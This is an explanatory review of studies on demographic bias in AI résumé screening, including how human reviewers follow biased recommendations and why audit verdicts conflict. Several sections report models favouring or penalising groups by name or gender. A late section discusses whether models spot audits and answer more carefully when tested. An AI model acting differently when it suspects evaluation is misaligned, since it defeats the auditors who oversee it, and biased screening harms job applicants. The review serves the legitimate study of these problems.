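Many employers have a person check the model's recommendations. A survey cited in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found that only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review in 2024. The study tested whether such reviewers correct a biased system.

In their experiment, 528 people screened résumés for 16 jobs, from housekeeper to nurse practitioner. They had four minutes to read a job description and five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. The researchers used work histories that other people had rated about equally good. Names and memberships, such as treasurer of an Asian student union, signalled race. All the candidates were men.

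In most rounds, each résumé carried a recommendation for or against an interview. The researchers set these recommendations themselves. For moderate bias, they copied preferences they had measured in real screening models. When White and Black candidates competed for high-status jobs, for example, 83.5% of the recommendations favoured White candidates. For severe bias, every recommendation favoured one group.

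With neutral recommendations or none, participants chose White and non-White candidates at equal rates. With biased recommendations, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. Their choices were as biased as the moderate recommendations and, HR Dive reports, only slightly less biased than the severe ones. They followed the bias whether it fitted common stereotypes or contradicted them, and experience with hiring or AI made no difference. Participants' opinion of the recommendations affected how much they were influenced, but distrust didn't always prevent them from following the bias. In *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, Norton (2026) notes that some people who rated the advice as poor or unimportant still shifted by nearly 50 percentage points under severe bias.

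The 90% figure comes from recommendations far more lopsided than those of the models in Gao and colleagues' audit, whose racial gaps were at most about 3 points, so it does not predict what would happen with those models. The candidates were also equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the advice. They might have overruled it more often if it had favoured someone clearly worse. In practice, though, a small bias matters most when candidates are nearly equal, which is also when a reviewer has least reason to object.

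The moderate condition is more relevant to an employer, because reviewers in that condition passed on the system's bias almost unchanged. Suppose a reviewer accepts 80% of a model's recommendations and decides the other 20% alone. If the model favours Black applicants by 3 points and the reviewer has no bias, the final gap is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 points. If the reviewer favours White applicants by 2 points, the gap falls to 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.0 points because the opposing biases partly cancel, not because the reviewer has better judgment.

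A reviewer who sees a few different people can hardly notice a gap of this size. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that rules requiring a human in the loop are therefore insufficient.

When participants took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before screening, they were up to 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) suggests including such tests in recruiter training, though one of the researchers, Aylin Caliskan, adds that developers and policymakers must share the responsibility.

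An employer could also have reviewers record their own ratings before they see the model's. The recruiters in the résumé-matching work described earlier saw the model's prediction first and almost always agreed with it. Wilson and colleagues did not test having reviewers rate first. Their participants saw the model's verdict without a written rationale, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rationale would help reviewers spot a biased recommendation or make the recommendation more persuasive.

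## Why audits reach different verdicts

Audits of language models disagree about which applicants the models favour. Vohra and Ravikiran point to a conflict from 2024. Armstrong and colleagues (2024) found that models penalised minority applicants, while Gaebler and colleagues (2024) found that they favoured women and minorities, even though both studies had models judge applications one at a time. The University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reported racial and gender bias in how three models ranked résumés.

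Later audits agree no more than earlier ones. An and colleagues (2025) had leading models score about 361,000 invented résumés, and they summarise the experiment in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. Sugat Chaturvedi and Rochana Chaturvedi ran more than 40 million simulations with Indian job advertisements, according to eWeek. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between pairs of CVs. In November 2026, researchers from Bocconi University published *Automating inequality?* in PNAS. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) describes the Bocconi study's design, and SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026) gives its main figures.

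| Audit | Models | Task | Signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | GPT | Judge one at a time | Names | Against minority applicants |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Several | Judge one at a time | Names | For women and minority applicants |
| University of Washington | Three | Rank résumés | Names | For White names, against Black men |
| An and colleagues | Several | Score one at a time | Names | For women, against Black men |
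| Chaturvedi and Chaturvedi | Mid-sized open models | Choose a man or a woman | Gender | For men, especially in higher-paying jobs |
| Rozado | 22 | Choose one of two | Names | Women chosen 56.9% of the time |
| Rozado | 22 | Score one at a time | Names | For women, d = 0.09 |
| *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* | Nine | Choose one of two | Names, awards, memberships | White men chosen least often, but GPT-5 near parity |
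| Bocconi University | Six | Score résumés | Names or stated gender | Near zero on average, with opposite gaps in different jobs |
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Five | Rate, decide, rank | Names | No gap significant after correction |

Some of these results are compatible, since a model can favour women and still disfavour Black men, but others conflict directly. Most of the audits differ in several ways at once, so comparing two of them rarely shows why their results differ. Finding the cause requires an experiment that changes one feature and keeps the rest the same.

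### Model generation

Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same postings and names, and only the oldest model favoured White and male names. A change between generations could therefore explain some conflicts between early and recent audits. It can't easily explain why audits from the same year disagree. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *JobFair*, already reported bias against men in résumé scoring in 2024. (Some of them worked for Holistic AI, a company that sells AI auditing.)

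An audit's result depends on the kind of model tested as well as the model's age. Rozado notes that the University of Washington researchers tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers. Software can then rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of a job description. Embedding models don't write assessments, so their bias may differ from that of a chat model released in the same year.

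In Rozado's experiment, models with built-in reasoning, such as o1-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were no less likely to favour women than models without it. This is only weak evidence about the effect of reasoning, because the models differed in many other ways and both kinds wrote long replies explaining their choices.

### One at a time or side by side

Rozado had 22 models judge the same CVs in pairs and one at a time. A group of models wrote ten CVs and ten job descriptions for each of 70 occupations. In the paired test, each of the 22 models received a job description and two CVs, one under a man's name and one under a woman's, and picked the better candidate. It saw every pair twice, with the names swapped. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of the 30,690 valid decisions, and all 22 significantly favoured women. When the models scored the CVs one at a time from 1 to 10, women's advantage was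 only d = 0.09.

These figures use different units, but a rough conversion is possible. If men's and women's scores form bell curves that are *d* standard deviations apart, a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man with probability

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a point. A *d* of 0.09 would put the woman ahead in about 53% of pairs. The actual 56.9% corresponds to a *d* of about 0.25, so the side-by-side format seems to have more than doubled the preference.

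The result from rating résumés one at a time is less secure. Rozado reports a t-statistic of 16.14 for all models together but no significant difference for any single model after correction. If 22 samples of equal size give a combined t-statistic of 16.14, at least one must have a t-statistic of 16.14 / √22 ≈ 3.4 or more, which would be significant even after correction. The two results are therefore inconsistent if the tests used the same ratings.

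Changing the format might also reverse a gap. In Lukk's (2026) experiment on charitable aid, models favoured minority claimants when they rated appeals one at a time but penalised some of them when they ranked appeals side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran designed their main audit to test whether this also happens in hiring, lending and medical triage.

The researchers took 12 applications from each field and put each under 40 names, five for every combination of four races and two genders. Five recent models judged them: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and two open models, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 397B. The models rated each application from 1 to 5, made a yes/no decision on it, and ranked sets of four candidates. In the main ranking test, the four applications differed in quality, and each race appeared equally often at every quality level and in every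 position across the sets. This let the researchers estimate the effect of race without making the test obvious to the models. The audit took 40,726 requests, including follow-up tests.

The table gives the hiring results for Black compared with White names. Positive figures favour Black names.

| Format | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 5 | 0.047 points | 0.002 to 0.092 |
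| Yes/no decision | −0.2 percentage points | −0.5 to 0.2 |
| Ranking of four | 0.03 positions | −0.15 to 0.20 |

The direction did not reverse, and the estimated difference between the rating and ranking gaps was 0.01 standard deviations. However, the interval for that estimate ran from −0.15 to 0.17, which is wide enough to include a reversal as large as the one in the aid experiment.

The researchers planned 36 comparisons. For each combination of three fields and three formats, they compared women with men, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White applicants. No difference remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

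In lending, the models rated Black names 0.045 points higher, three times the standard error of 0.015. If this had been the only planned test, the result would have been significant at the 1% level. Hiring ratings were also higher for Black names, as were the ratings from four of the five models. Vohra and Ravikiran accept that a reader could see a small, consistent advantage for Black names in the ratings.

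### What a null result can rule out

An audit may find no gap because the models are fair or because the test is too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for the second possibility by adding a gap of known size to the triage rankings and seeing whether the analysis found it.

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
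| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted gaps, but the method could distinguish only the two larger gaps from zero. The disputed gaps are closer in size to the smaller planted gaps.

An equivalence test is a more direct way to check whether a gap is small. Researchers use an ordinary significance test to check whether the data are incompatible with a gap of zero, and an equivalence test to check whether they are incompatible with a gap as large as some margin, which should be chosen in advance. The equivalence test succeeds if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies within that margin on both sides of zero.

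For ratings, Vohra and Ravikiran used a margin of 0.090 points, the gap between Black and White claimants in the aid experiment. Their estimate for hiring was 0.047 with a standard error of 0.023, so the 90% interval is

$$0.047 \pm 1.645 \times 0.023 \approx 0.01 \text{ to } 0.085$$

This lies just inside the margin, so the test succeeds. But the interval also excludes zero, so these data support a small gap in favour of Black names better than no gap.

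For rankings, the margin was 0.067 positions. The researchers disclose that they collected 3,000 more rankings after seeing the first result, because the first sample was too small for a useful test. The combined estimate was 0.008 positions, and the test put any gap between Black and White names below 0.052. The margin came from a penalty against Asian claimants in the aid experiment, but the test compared Black and White names, so it doesn't rule out a penalty of that size against Asian job applicants. It also doesn't cover the other fields, where the researchers could reliably detect only ranking gaps of at least 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage.

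### Forced choices and ties

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed the models to give equal ranks. When four applications differed only in the race suggested by the name, only in a hobby, or only in a neighbourhood, the models tied them every time. When the applications varied in quality, the models never tied all four. A tie is the correct answer for otherwise identical applications, but it doesn't show which group a model would favour when applicants are close but not equal.

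The researchers allowed ties because they expected position to be the only consistent influence on a forced choice. Rozado's results contradict that expectation. The models in that study had to choose, and they chose women more often even though women and men appeared equally often in each position.

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* tests both rules. The researchers created pairs of equally qualified candidates and pairs in which one candidate was better qualified, then had nine models choose with and without the option to abstain. For software engineering jobs, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 99% of equal pairs, GPT-5 on 98% and Llama 3.1 8B on 18%. When models did choose, they picked women more often than men and Black candidates more often than White ones, whether or not they could abstain.

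Allowing ties therefore seems to affect the size of the gap more than its direction. Suppose a model favours women 60 to 40 whenever it chooses. If it has to choose in every pair, the gap is 20 percentage points. If it abstains on 98% of pairs, the gap across all pairs is 0.02 × 20 = 0.4 points. The same model would look badly biased to an auditor who forces a choice and nearly fair to one who allows ties.

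A model may also abstain when one candidate is better, leaving the employer to find another way to decide. Llama 3.3 70B abstained on 96% of the equal software engineering pairs, but it also abstained on 26% of the unequal pairs and identified the better candidate in only 72% of them.

### Order and labels

Models often favour the first candidate in a list. In Rozado's paired choices, they picked the first CV 63.5% of the time, and 21 of the 22 models had this preference. It was about twice as strong as their preference for women, measured from an even split (13.5 percentage points against 6.9).

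The order in which candidates appear creates a false gap between groups only if the auditor places one group first more often. Suppose a model ignores gender but picks the first candidate 63.5% of the time, and women come first in 60% of the pairs. Women will then win 0.6 × 63.5% + 0.4 × 36.5% = 52.7% of the time, and men 47.3%. Showing every pair in both orders, as Tan and colleagues did, removes this gap.

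Labels can have the same effect. When Rozado replaced the men's names with "Candidate A" and the women's with "Candidate B", the models chose A 52.3% of the time. A count by gender would have suggested a bias towards men, even though the models had no names to infer gender from. When Rozado alternated the labels between men and women, the gap disappeared.

Vohra and Ravikiran found a smaller order effect, perhaps because their candidates differed in quality. Coming first was worth 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect in the rankings was 0.049. The difference between the two is 0.045, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.167 to 0.057, so the data don't establish which is larger. (The interval is lopsided because the researchers compared the order effect with the largest of twelve demographic estimates. Random error tends to inflate the largest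 of several estimates, and resampling the data inflates it further.)

The researchers conclude that audit verdicts depend more on how an audit is designed than on demographic bias. Their results support this only weakly. The order effect was not reliably larger than the demographic effect, and neither the format nor the wording of the question had a detectable effect on the gaps.

### A false gap from unequal applications

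Vohra and Ravikiran rewrote the rating instruction in two ways and tried each version on a subset of the hiring applications. Under the first version, applications with Black names averaged 3.01 and those with White names averaged 3.43. The change of wording at first seemed to have turned a slight advantage for Black names into a penalty of 0.42 points.

The cause was the way the researchers had matched names to applications. Their schedule gave each application only some of the names, and Black names fell more often on weaker applications. Under the original instruction, the applications that carried Black names in this subset averaged 2.96, and those that carried White names averaged 3.39. The effect of the new wording is the change in the gap:

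$$(3.01 - 3.43) - (2.96 - 3.39) = -0.42 + 0.43 = 0.01$$

A statistical model comparing the same applications under both instructions also estimated an effect close to zero (−0.01). The researchers then repeated the test, giving each application equal numbers of names from every group. The apparent penalty disappeared, with Black names averaging 3.23 and White names 3.17.

A researcher can easily make this mistake by assigning 40 names in rotation to 12 applications. Because 12 and 40 are both divisible by 4, each application receives only every fourth name. If the list of names follows a regular pattern by race, some applications may never receive a name from a particular group. Every name still appears on some application and the totals look balanced, so the error is visible only in a table of which names went with which applications.

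### Names and other signals

Stating an applicant's gender can have a stronger effect than implying it with a name. When Rozado added a "Gender: Male" or "Gender: Female" line to the CVs, the share of choices that went to women rose from 56.9% to 58.9%. Adding pronouns after the name helped both men and women. When only one candidate in a pair had them, the models chose that candidate 53.0% of the time.

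In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, models usually abstained less often when awards or memberships signalled the candidates' groups than when names did. These explicit signals included awards from associations for members of a particular group. With them, the models wrongly preferred a White man to an equally qualified candidate at a rate of 0.14, compared with an average of 0.24 for the other groups. A model may react more strongly to an award than to a name because the award makes the group clearer, or because the model gives some awards more credit than others. An audit that uses only names avoids the second possibility, but a model may not recognise the group from the name. Vohra and Ravikiran did not check whether their models recognised the race each name was meant to suggest.

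In the Bocconi study, models wrote résumés and models then assessed them, so the wording could signal gender, which it cannot do in audits that use identical résumés. Elass (2024) preregistered the experiment in *Generative AI and Labor Market Discrimination* with three conditions: the model was told that the job seeker was a woman, that the job seeker was a man, or nothing about gender. The main experiment produced 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations. According to Bot Mutiny, a classifier could still identify the intended gender with 81% accuracy after the researchers had removed direct references to it. An applicant who uses a model to write a résumé may therefore reveal their gender through the wording, and a screening model could respond to that even if the résumé has no name on it.

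In the same report, a stated gender and a gendered name did not always produce the same pattern of scores. Two audits of the same model can therefore disagree if they signal gender differently.

### Country

The Indian experiment is the clearest exception to the recent results favouring women. It used 332,044 real job advertisements from India's National Career Services portal, and eWeek reports that the models tended to recommend men, especially for higher-paying jobs. As in Rozado's study, the models had to choose between equally qualified men and women, but the result was the opposite.

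The Indian setting may have caused this, but we can't tell from the experiment, because the models and the mix of jobs also differed from Rozado's. Model size is an unlikely explanation, because Rozado's 22 models included small open ones, and they favoured women too. A foreign setting doesn't always lead models to favour men. When Hoffstedde and colleagues converted mostly American résumés into the Japanese format, the models still gave higher scores to résumés with women's names.

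None of these audits isolates the effect of country, because none has the same models judge equivalent applications for the same occupations in two countries.

### Averages that cancel

Gender gaps in individual occupations can cancel out in a model's average. In the Bocconi study, the average gap in screening scores was close to zero, but models gave women lower scores in some male-dominated occupations and higher scores in some female-dominated ones. SMC España quotes Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, who was not involved in the study, as putting the difference at about 2.7% of the score in the most segregated occupations. Where women make up less than 10% of the workforce, a woman's chance of passing the first filter was 4.8 percentage points lower.

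An audit can find an average gap near zero because of the mix of jobs it tests. Suppose a model rates women 4 points lower than men as electricians and 4 points higher as nurses. An audit with equal numbers of both jobs finds no average gap. If a building firm uses the same model to rate 90 electricians and 10 nurses, the average gap is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × 4 = −3.2 points, and every woman who applies there as an electrician is rated 4 points lower.

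Carrasco Farré suggests that this cancellation explains why earlier studies contradicted one another. It may explain some of the conflicts over gender, but it doesn't fit Rozado's results, where women were ahead in all 70 occupations and their lead was significant in all but carpentry.

In both studies, women did better in occupations that already employ more women. Rozado found a correlation of 0.48 between the share of choices that went to women in an occupation and women's share of its American workforce. But Rozado's models also had a general preference for women, which kept women ahead even in male-dominated jobs. The Bocconi models had almost no such preference, so the gap changed direction between male-dominated and female-dominated jobs. Having to choose between candidates may account for part of the preference in Rozado's models, since it was much weaker when they scored CVs one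 at a time.

Race gaps can also vary by job. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, White men generally had the lowest selection rates, but the differences were smaller or reversed for a German-speaking sales job. The comparison included only a few jobs, so it is hard to tell whether the language requirement was the reason.

### Simple prompts and realistic use

Vohra and Ravikiran found small gaps using very simple prompts. Their instruction was only to rate the application's "priority" from 1 to 5, without explanation. Karvonen and Marks found large racial gaps only after adding a company description, so larger gaps could appear in an employer's system even if Vohra and Ravikiran's figures are correct.

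This objection is good, but it doesn't account for the older models that Karvonen and Marks used. The difference between the two studies could come from the models, the prompts or both. Testing both prompts on the same current models would show which, but neither study did this. The prompts also suppressed reasoning wherever possible. The exploratory rerun with reasoning suggested a smaller gap, but the estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

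The Bocconi results are further evidence that a prompt can affect ratings more than a candidate's name does. Carrasco Farré reports that telling the models to be neutral had almost no effect, while telling them to favour women raised women's scores by more than 20%, several times the gap between men's and women's scores in the most segregated occupations. An employer whose prompt includes a hiring policy can't rely on an audit run without that policy.

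Another version of the objection is that models recognise a simple audit as a test and answer more carefully. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models their own earlier requests and asked what each was for. When the possible answers included a test of fairness, the models chose it for every set of identical applications with names associated with different races. But they also chose it for 74% of control sets with no racial difference, so the question seems to have suggested the answer. When the models answered in their own words, they described 89% of the obvious tests as tests of fairness, but only 2% of the disguised rankings and none of the single applications.

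The gaps were small even in the formats that the models rarely described as tests, which counts against this explanation. But it doesn't rule the explanation out, because a model's description of a request may omit something that affected its answer, just as its stated reasons for a rating can.

The researchers also had models submit their decisions through function calls, as hiring software might. They write that this changed nothing, but their estimate is imprecise. The callback gap was 1.5 percentage points in favour of Black names, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.2 to 4.2. These data are consistent with a gap in favour of Black names twice as large as the gap in favour of white names that Kline and colleagues found among large employers.

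### Disagreements that remain

Auditors can remove false gaps caused by order, labels and unequal applications by balancing all three, and they can keep opposite gaps from cancelling out by reporting each occupation separately. They can't resolve the choice between rating and comparing the same way, because employers do both. Employers use scores to decide who clears a cut-off, and may use direct comparisons to decide who gets the last interview. Rozado's small gap in scores and larger gap in choices can both be correct, and an employer needs the result that matches how it uses the model.

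Commercial interest makes some results harder to accept. In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, researchers at Eightfold, which sells hiring software, compared the company's own model with general-purpose models. They reported that Eightfold's model was more accurate and had smaller group gaps. Outsiders can't easily repeat the evaluation because the model is proprietary. The comparison also used past hiring decisions to measure accuracy, a practice that *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* objects to because those decisions may themselves be biased.

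It is still unexplained why the 2024 audits reached conflicting results on race. Armstrong et al. and Gaebler et al. used the same basic format in the same year, so neither format nor a long gap between model generations is an obvious cause. Their models and application materials differed, and separating the effects of the two would require running the same models on both sets of materials.

Vohra and Ravikiran gave the original appeals from the charitable-aid experiment to their five models. The Asian penalty in rankings was 0.064 positions, close to the published 0.067, and the Black advantage in ratings was 0.193 points, compared with the published 0.090. Both confidence intervals included zero, but the effects were in the same directions as the published ones. The researchers suggest that something in the aid materials produced the original reversal, but they could not identify what it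 was. Researchers could run a similar test of the 2024 hiring audits on current models, but not on any of the original models that developers have since withdrawn.
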